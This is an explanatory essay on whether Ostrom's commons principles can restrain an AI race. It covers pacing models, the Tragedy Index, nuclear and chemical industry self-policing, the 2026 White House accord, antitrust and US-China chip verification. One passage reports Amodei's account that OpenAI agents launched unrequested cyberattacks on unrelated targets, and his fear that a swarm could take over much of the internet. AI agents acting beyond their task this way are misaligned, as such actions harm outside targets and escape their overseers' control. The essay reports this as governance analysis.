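In the other reading, the shared resource is safety. Researchers need time to learn how to control more capable systems, and a company that moves faster leaves everyone with less of it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter on the danger of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would divert money and effort from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

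In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, or slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this choice with two firms, each of which can move at any speed from a complete pause to a full race. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in one version of the model both firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can move.

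The table applies both frameworks to the two readings. Frontier companies are those that train the most capable models of the day.

| Slot | If the ingredients are the commons | If the margin of safety is the commons |
|---|---|---|
| Resource system | The pooled data, chips, models, tests and energy | The gap between what AI can do and what developers can keep safe |
| Resource units | Hours of computing time or upkeep, units of electricity | Each advance in capability that narrows the gap |
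| Governance system | Trusts, cooperatives, licences, public agencies | Company policies, national laws, any pact between developers |
| Actors | Contributors, users and funders | Frontier companies and governments |
| Position rules | Who is a contributor, user or steward | Who is a developer, inspector or judge |
| Boundary rules | Who may join the pool | Which developers the limits cover |
| Choice rules | What members may take and must give | How fast to advance, and when to test or pause |
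| Aggregation rules | A vote or an administrator divides the resource | Without a joint decision, the fastest developer sets the pace |
| Information rules | Members publish what they use and contribute | Developers disclose capabilities that they could otherwise hide |
| Payoff rules | Contributors get access | The leader may win a prize, while everyone shares the danger |
| Scope rules | Access to the ingredients | The speed or riskiness of development |

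### Closer to a chimney than a pasture

Unlike a herder, who wants the grass, an AI company uses up the safety margin as a side effect of making something else, much as a power station uses up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. In *The Challenge of Common-Pool Resources*, Ostrom (2008) listed carbon dioxide dumping alongside overfishing and deforestation, so her idea of a commons already included pollution sinks.

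Polluters, unlike herders, may neither suffer from the damage they do nor notice it. A sink therefore needs rules that limit what users put in, and somebody has to measure the damage deliberately.

AI also differs from a chimney in that the margin of safety recovers only if people do safety research, whereas oceans and forests remove some carbon dioxide without anyone's help. The findings can help every company that learns of them, so each company has some reason to leave the research to others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* proposes that the companies do this research together.

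Emissions from different chimneys add up, so each owner who cuts back reduces the total. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead treats the danger from AI as depending only on the leader's capability. Suppose two companies start at a capability of 100, and safety methods can handle 110 at first and 10 more each year. If one company advances by 20 a year, it reaches 140 after two years, when safety methods can handle only 130. The other company could stop without changing either figure. In reality, the danger may also grow with the number of companies that have risky systems, and then the second company's restraint would help somewhat.

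### Six differences and the principles they weaken

| | Pasture or fishery | AI race | Principles weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Many users can do well | The first to finish may take most of the gain | 2 (fair shares), 5 (graduated sanctions) |
| Origin | Nature supplies the resource and sets its rate of regrowth | Companies create the capabilities and much of the safety research | 1 (boundaries), 2 (rules that fit the place) |
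| Effect of one user | Everyone's use adds up | One fast developer can undo the others' restraint | 1 (boundaries) |
| Harm | Users can often recover from a bad year | The first catastrophe may be the last | 3 (changing the rules), 5 (graduated sanctions) |
| Danger point | Users can often learn it by experience | Nobody knows where it is | 2 (rules that fit the place), 4 (monitoring the resource) |
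| Victims | Mostly the users | Mostly people who build no AI | 3 (a say in the rules), 7 (a right to organise) |

The last column includes every principle except conflict resolution and nesting. Unknown danger points are not unique to AI, and in the climate experiments, not knowing the danger point was enough to make most groups fail.

Treating computing power as the AI commons suggests a partial remedy for the weakened boundaries. A new company can enter the AI race by building a data centre, whereas nobody can add more mountain pasture at Törbel. But the company needs specialised chips, and Garrido-Merchán notes that a handful of firms control their production. Access to computing power can therefore be restricted, which makes it a poor example of a commons but could help limit who enters the race.

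People outside the companies have no such remedy. A pact among developers could satisfy all eight principles and still expose the public to a risk it never accepted. Stern meant his call for wider participation to cover such "risk commons" too.

### What a prize does to the dilemma

A company that comes second in an AI race may get very little, unlike a second-place herder, who still has milk to sell. In an invented example, two companies weigh such a prize against a shared danger. Each can be careful or rush. The first to finish wins 100 and the other gets nothing. A company that rushes always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner rushed, there is some chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and leaves each company with a loss of 1,000.

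| A company's average result | 2% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 78 | −10 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | −20 | −100 |
| Both rush | 29 | −55 |

With a 2 per cent risk, each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 10 per cent risk, each does best by copying its rival. This is an assurance game, in which two companies that trust each other to be careful have no reason to cheat. The race changes from one game to the other at a risk of about 4.5 per cent. Promises to be careful could therefore achieve a good deal if both companies believed the risk was high, but a company that believed it was low would still be tempted to rush.

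*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of catastrophe does not affect companies' decisions because a catastrophe would hit winner and loser alike. In the example, this is true only when a company's rival will rush anyway, because the danger is then the same whatever the company does, and only the prize matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the incentive to race comes from the prize and how much from the shared hazard.

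*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that rank matters. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and they responded to what their opponent had done before, as Ostrom's conditional cooperators do. But those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, whereas a herder with fewer cows than his neighbour does not usually have more reason to break the rules.

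Sharing the prize would reduce the temptation. The fur seal treaty similarly gave a share of the skins to countries that stopped hunting at sea. But a company that expects to win would give up more than one that expects to lose.

### A first breach that costs nothing

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) calls Ostrom's principles "alignment operators", meaning that they change what people or AI agents gain from dealing with one another so that cooperation is more rewarding. He writes about AI agents working inside firms, but his main example also shows what goes wrong when a single breach could be disastrous.

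The example is a prisoner's dilemma scored in years of jail. If both players cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve two years each. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does. Harré adds a penalty of λk years for each defection, where k is the number of times the player has defected before and λ sets the severity. If λ is 0.4, the first defection carries no penalty, the second adds 0.4 years and the third adds 0.8. The fourth adds 1.2 years, and is the first to add more than the year that defecting saves.

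A player who looks ahead may stop defecting earlier, because each defection raises the penalty for later ones. Forgiving an AI agent's first mistake makes sense inside a firm that can correct it, but a company that rushes out a dangerous system may cause harm that no one can correct.

Harré also assumes that an enforcer already exists. The firm imposes the penalty from above and counts every defection correctly, whereas rival companies would first have to agree on an enforcer and pay for it. He expects organisations with better rules to outgrow the others, but this can happen only if some organisations survive. His real-world examples also fit the principles loosely. He treats the circuit breakers that restrain automated trading as graduated sanctions, although they respond to the level of risk and not to a trader's record.

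### How the Tragedy Index is built

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to measure how hard different problems of this kind are to solve. He introduced his Tragedy Index in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. It grades five conditions: how many independent actors there are, how much each one's choice harms others, how strongly each is tempted to defect when others do, how much all would gain from restraint, and how hard an agreement would be to enforce. A grade of Low counts as 10, Medium as 100, High as 1,000 and Extreme as 10,000. The index is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, so for AI it is

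(1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000)^(1/5) ≈ 3,981.

| | Actors | Harm to others | Temptation | Gain from restraint | Enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| AI, if losses are recoverable | High | High | High | High | Extreme | 1,585 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Nuclear security | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
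| Bank runs | Extreme | High | High | Medium | High | 1,000 |

Dasdan used proof-checking software to verify the arithmetic, but the grades are his own judgements. Moving one grade by a single step changes the index by a factor of about 1.58, so lowering AI's grades by three steps in total would bring it down to the level of climate change. An earlier version of the paper gave climate change 631 and security rivalry between states 398. Dasdan has since regraded both, the latter for the nuclear age, but left AI's grades unchanged, so AI's lead over state rivalry fell from tenfold to fourfold.

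The gap between the scores also depends on the multiplying factor of ten, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. If each grade were worth twice the one below it, starting with 2 for Low, AI would score about 12 and climate change 8. AI would still rank as harder, but it would no longer look several times harder.

Dasdan grades the number of actors in AI as High because he counts states and everyone who develops or deploys AI. For a pact among a few frontier companies, a grade of Low would be more consistent with his grade for nuclear security, and would reduce AI's score to 1,585. His Extreme grade for temptation is also uncertain. He accepts that some models of an AI race are assurance games over at least part of their range, and in the example above the temptation depended on the risk.

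The fourth condition may even be scored backwards. A larger gain from restraint raises the index, although Dasdan acknowledges that it can make cooperation easier to sustain, because everyone has more to lose if cooperation breaks down. If the grades for this condition were reversed, so that Extreme counted as Low and Medium as High, AI would score 1,000 and bank runs would have the highest score in the table, at 1,585.

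Bank runs also show why the score should not be treated as a forecast. They score as high as climate change because Dasdan grades each problem as if its remedy did not exist, but with deposit insurance, people whose savings are within the insured limit have no reason to join a run.

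## Could a few AI companies police one another?

There are only a few leading AI companies, and each would suffer if a rival caused a disaster. Other industries have policed themselves in similar circumstances, most successfully when members inspected one another and a regulator could step in. In September 2026, six American companies signed an accord on safety audits that includes no penalties and no limit on how fast they may advance. Two economic models suggest what the accord lacks. In one, companies can restrain each other if the danger is high enough and they can see each other's progress. In the other, audits reduce the danger but leave every company with as much reason to race as before.

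### Two industries after a disaster

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Each operator had reason to worry about the others, because another accident anywhere might lead the government to close every plant. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

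About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes staff from other operators to each plant to watch people at work and grade the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but has shown them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face the others. A poor grade can also raise the company's premiums at a mutual insurer that the operators own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this system with its power to shut a plant.

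The institute's peer pressure on the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania worked much better once the Commission had acted. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then condemned the company's management in a letter to its board, and the chief executive and president soon left.

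Unplanned reactor shutdowns across the industry fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Regulation and equipment also improved over this period, so the decline was not all due to the institute. The institute also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, damage that neither the institute nor the regulator had caught.

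The chemical industry began with much weaker rules. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety. Members had to promise to follow the codes, but at first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish violations.

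*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examined the results using official data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. It found that dirtier firms were more likely to join, and that after the programme began its members improved more slowly than other chemical firms. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Membership may have given firms a good reputation without their having to earn it by polluting less.

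The same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason is that accidents are expensive and public, whereas neighbours may never notice a gradual release of chemicals. If AI companies behave similarly, a voluntary programme could reduce embarrassing incidents without slowing advances in capability that outsiders cannot see. The chemical industry later required members to get outside certification.

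Unlike AI companies, most nuclear operators could share what they learned about safety without helping a competitor, because they sold electricity in separate territories.

### From a call for pacing to an accord

Employees of AI companies called for restraint before the companies did. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

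On 12 September the chief executive of Anthropic published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, against targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

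1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once. Banking has a precedent in supervisors who work inside the banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

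*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. An antitrust suit followed. Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's help.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

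- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

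The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that turning the measures into law might make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the one-page accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The same report shows how much money is at stake by citing Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

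The accord had no deadlines until the companies met a government task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold its first board review. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

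### Scoring the accord

The grades below show how well the accord meets Ostrom's principles when treated as a pact among companies that share a margin of safety. They are judgements based on the accord's published terms and the December dates.

| Principle | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Partly | Six companies signed, but nothing obliges another developer to join |
| 2. Rules that fit the place | Partly | The controls address known dangers, but no rule limits speed |
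| 3. A say in the rules | Yes, for the companies | They update the standards together, but the public has no part in this |
| 4. Monitoring | Partly | Outsiders check each company, but report to its own board |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | No | There are no penalties of any size |
| 6. Conflict resolution | No | Nobody has the job of settling a dispute between signatories |
| 7. A recognised right to organise | Partly | The president signed, but his signature does not change antitrust law |
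| 8. Nested enterprises | Partly | Each company has several layers of control, but only meetings and a task force connect the companies |

The accord fully meets only one principle, and only from the companies' point of view. It is also very new, and the users of most lasting commons added to their rules over many years.

Monitoring is the most important weakness, because penalties are useless if nobody detects a breach. Farmers near Valencia see for themselves whether a neighbour takes water out of turn. Under the accord, Google's auditor reports to Google's directors, and nobody has to tell OpenAI what the auditor found. The audits would therefore give little reassurance to a company that will hold back only if its rivals do. The nuclear institute deals with this problem by sending people from other operators on inspections and showing the grades to all the chief executives.

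### When it pays to hold back together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, asks when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government's help. If the leading company's capability exceeds what safety methods can handle, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Five quantities determine what they do:

- g is the speed at which safety methods improve, as a fraction of the companies' top speed.
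- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own capability rises.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability rises.
- r is the rate at which it discounts future profit.
- λ is the effective hazard. The real danger may grow during a race, so λ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same amount.

Suppose that the companies start level, at the limit of what is safe. If both pace, they advance at speed g and stay safe, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but they face the hazard. For each unit of current profit, the two choices are worth

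pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)),  racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing pays both companies at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by pacing. They should accept this loss if the hazard they avoid is at least as large.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is one half, so the hazard must be at least 0.5, and it is 0.9. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.34, so both companies would do better to pace.

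The companies may still race. A company that slows down alone loses growth from its own capability while its rival keeps taking its customers. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. At a hazard of 0.9, a company should slow down if its rival will do the same, but race if its rival will race whatever happens. Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain restraint from this starting point. Above 1, it no longer makes sense for both companies to race regardless of what the other does.

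In the middle range, the companies' expectations of one another can decide the outcome, so public endorsements of pacing could matter even though nobody can enforce them. But the threat that holds the pact together is severe. In one version, both companies race forever if either departs from pacing, which is the opposite of Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder because it delays this response. If a rival sees a company's work only when the company releases a product, the company can race in secret until then and build a lead that the rival can never close. The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability exceeds the safe level.

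| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of racing in secret | Value of continuing to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

If the delay is longer than about 0.61, companies gain by cheating and the pact fails. The delay is in the model's own units of time, which can't be converted into months without the real values of α, β and the other parameters. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release. The first step of Amodei's plan could therefore also shorten the delay, provided that the evaluators tell the other companies what they find.

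The model makes some things easier than they would be in reality. It has only two companies, and both know how fast safety methods are improving and where the danger begins. But its companies care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would have more reason to pace.

### Why audits leave the race as fast as before

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, follows three companies through a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

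In Gan's main case, racing companies spend half of their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06 per cent and finish in 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. They would still finish because their supply of computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 per cent.

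The difference arises because a company that speeds up bears only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two would also be ruined, and improves its chance of winning the prize at their expense. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25 points on the model's scale of cumulative danger, which is just enough to compensate for delayed profits. A racing company would need a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the benefit. It would need another 7.5 points to make up for its lower chance of winning, or 8.25 in all.

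Gan then removes one force at a time. He also repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology, one with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | High danger | Lower danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in a race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance without the prize for speed | 12% | About 10% |
| Chance if each company counts all the danger it adds | 33% | About 8% |
| Chance under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
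| Prize's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one weakens the other. A company that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including a better chance of winning, were three times as valuable. On average, the prize accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in the high-danger case and less than half in the other case, so the common claim that competition for profit drives the race is only partly right in this model.

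The accord changes neither force. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but a safer company can take the risk of going faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing companies raise their share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all they have left. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, while a common rule with the same share for safety would cut it to 4 per cent. The audits would not slow anyone down, but they would still be worth having, since a fall of 21 percentage points is large.

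Restraint by one company does little better. If one of the three adopted the common rule's pace alone, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 per cent. The race would also be shorter with more rivals, taking almost 28 months with two companies and less than 15 with four.

Many of these figures come from Gan's inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then set the contest for the prize to the strength that would produce this share. The model is therefore not independent evidence that the contest is that strong. No strength of contest would produce the assumed share if the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe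 were below about 12 per cent. The direction of the results is more reliable than the numbers. When the takeoff period is 36 months instead of 18, a common rule still slows the companies greatly, to 84 months.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it can. They disagree largely because their models give companies different options after a rival cheats. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot punish a rival by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can observe their rivals and respond. Real companies can respond too, but they see one another's work late and incompletely, so whether a pledge would last depends heavily on how much they are required to reveal.

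### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn price-fixing without considering its possible benefits, but they weigh the good and bad effects of many other agreements. A joint promise to improve products more slowly is legally risky because customers normally benefit from faster improvement.

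Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. There is also good reason to distrust rivals who agree to slow down. In 1969 the government sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced smog, and they settled without admitting guilt.

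Hanley and Rao argue that AI companies need no antitrust exemption, and much of what the accord covers supports their argument. A company can hire an auditor without its rivals' agreement, and courts already judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by weighing their effects. If the government set a speed limit by law, the companies would not need a private agreement. An exemption could also shelter the price-fixing and market-sharing that antitrust law exists to prevent.

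Their argument is less convincing for a private pact on speed itself, the part that would slow the race in Gan's model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Companies that fear a lawsuit may avoid sharing the information that restraint depends on. Official approval limited to exchanging safety findings and evaluators' reports would address this concern without letting the companies discuss prices or customers.

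### Who should set the pace?

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people give up on coordination too easily. She argued that a race likely to kill the winner is not worth winning, so a company that understands the danger may have reason to stop even if others continue. She also pointed out that societies have held back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, without a world government. The events of September 2026 partly support her argument, since several fierce rivals endorsed pacing soon after one of them proposed it. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range also fits her argument, because companies in that range mainly need to trust one another. But a company can endorse a slowdown without giving anything up, and the document that the companies signed later that month did not include one.

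David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects that companies should not set their own pace. Even under a pact that worked perfectly, they could choose a pace that is too fast or too slow for everyone else, because Gan's common rule maximises only the companies' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and its gains from better medicine or cheaper services.

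Companies would keep some influence even if a government made the decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes a warning from critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would have that effect. In Gan's model, companies race more slowly when there are fewer of them, so a rule that shut out newcomers might both reduce the danger and enrich the established companies.

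The nuclear industry offers a compromise in which companies inspect one another but a regulator keeps the final say. Some proposals for AI would also copy the industry's insurance requirements. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that AI developers should be liable for catastrophic harm and required to insure against it, as nuclear operators are. American reactor operators must also help pay for a very large accident at any plant, even another company's.

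If AI companies insured one another, each would have a financial reason to watch the rest. Suppose five companies share all accident losses equally, and one has a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. Inspections costing $50 million a year would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. Each of the other four would owe $2 billion after an accident, so the inspections would save it an average of $60 million a year. Any one of them would gain even if it paid for all the inspections itself, which would solve the second-order dilemma of who will do the monitoring.

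The arrangement could also make the insured company careless, because it would bear only $2 billion of its own $10 billion loss. To discourage this, premiums would have to rise after bad inspection reports, as they do for reactors. Insurance would slow the race only if companies that advanced faster had to pay more. Even then, it could not cover the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe could destroy the companies themselves or kill the people the fund was meant to compensate.

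## Could rival states restrain an AI race?

The nuclear operators who inspect one another know that a regulator can shut their plants. No authority has similar power over the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks, warn each other of serious AI incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted a limit on how fast its companies may advance, and enforcing one would require inspections that neither had agreed to.

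### Who would do the state's work?

In the Raymond Basin, a judge bound the one company that refused to cut its pumping, but nobody can do that to a great power. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes that governments have agreed to submit to it, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. The parties themselves must therefore recognize the agreement, enforce it and act as the last resort. The table lists a possible substitute for each of Ostrom's principles.

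| Principle | Possible substitute between the two states | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A pact covering both countries' developers, with joint control over who else gets advanced chips | Washington restricts chips to stay ahead of China |
| 2. Rules that fit the place | Limits tied to what models can do, with similar sacrifices on both sides | No limits |
| 3. A say in the rules | Negotiation as equals, with a voice for other countries | The two governments talk, and the rest are outside |
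| 4. Monitoring | Satellites and spies, plus agreed inspections | No agreed inspections |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Matching steps, such as suspending some chip licences, then all of them | None agreed |
| 6. Conflict resolution | A hotline and regular meetings | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 7. A recognised right to organise | A treaty that would outlast the leaders who signed it | No treaty |
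| 8. Nested enterprises | Each government enforces the pact on its own companies | A voluntary accord in America, and promised laws in China |

Chip licences would suit graduated sanctions because Washington could withdraw them a few at a time. But the threat of losing them works only while China wants the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, Washington will lose this leverage. Farmers at the tail of a canal lose theirs in a similar way when concrete headworks make their labour unnecessary.

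### What inspectors would need to see

A limit on AI development is harder to check than a limit on missiles, because most of the activity takes place inside computers. Inspectors would have to follow that activity through four stages.

| Stage | What outsiders can learn by themselves | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many each country has, because few firms make the best ones | Smuggled chips, and some of those made at home |
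| Data centres | Where the large ones are, from satellite images and electricity use | What the chips inside are doing |
| Training runs | Very little | The size and purpose of the run |
| Models kept inside companies | Almost nothing before release | What the model can do, and whether it is helping to build the next one |

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the third stage. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the copies came from permitted training. The sample could be small. If 1 per cent of the chips at a declared site were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

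Sampling can't detect cheating at a site that inspectors don't know about. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 100,000 chips three months, and a country with a million chips hides 5 per cent of them. If the 50,000 hidden chips can work together, they will finish the run in six months, or in three if better methods halve the computing needed. An accurate count of chips would therefore slow a cheat down without stopping it, which is useful only if the other side discovers the cheating in time.

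In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check the computing done on thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistle-blowers. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

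The last stage is the most difficult because a company can improve a finished model, or use it for research, without another huge training run. Checks on chips may therefore miss important progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the pact collapsed when progress stayed hidden for long enough.

Each side also refuses to open parts of its AI development to inspection. Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that China cannot accept outside access to its training processes or to model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. American companies treat much of the same information as trade secrets, and even their own government lacks the staff and legal powers to examine it fully. Both sides have good reason for caution, because an inspector could take a model by copying its weights, whereas someone who counts the fish in a shared fishery can't leave with the stock.

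Rival states have accepted intrusive checks before. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could watch the gates of a chip factory in a similar way, but this would not work for an AI model, which can be dangerous without leaving the building.

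### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In July 2025 the American government published a plan called *Winning the AI Race*. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Burrows introduces an argument that AI has no agreed finish line and that any lead may be short-lived. If so, the loser has less to fear than governments suppose, and restraint should be easier. But governments act on what they believe, and according to Chatham House, each side imagines the prize as an advantage its rival could never match.

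Chatham House adds that the US government has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that it currently prefers to do neither. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). American voters may be more willing to accept limits. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55 per cent of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development (cited in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

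China's leaders talk more readily about safeguards. Xi Jinping urged them on Trump at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In early November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. These statements suggest that Beijing takes the danger seriously, but they do not commit it to admitting inspectors. A country that is behind may also favour limits that would mainly hold back the country ahead.

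The September summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of models. But public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

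Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the agreement restricts only how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

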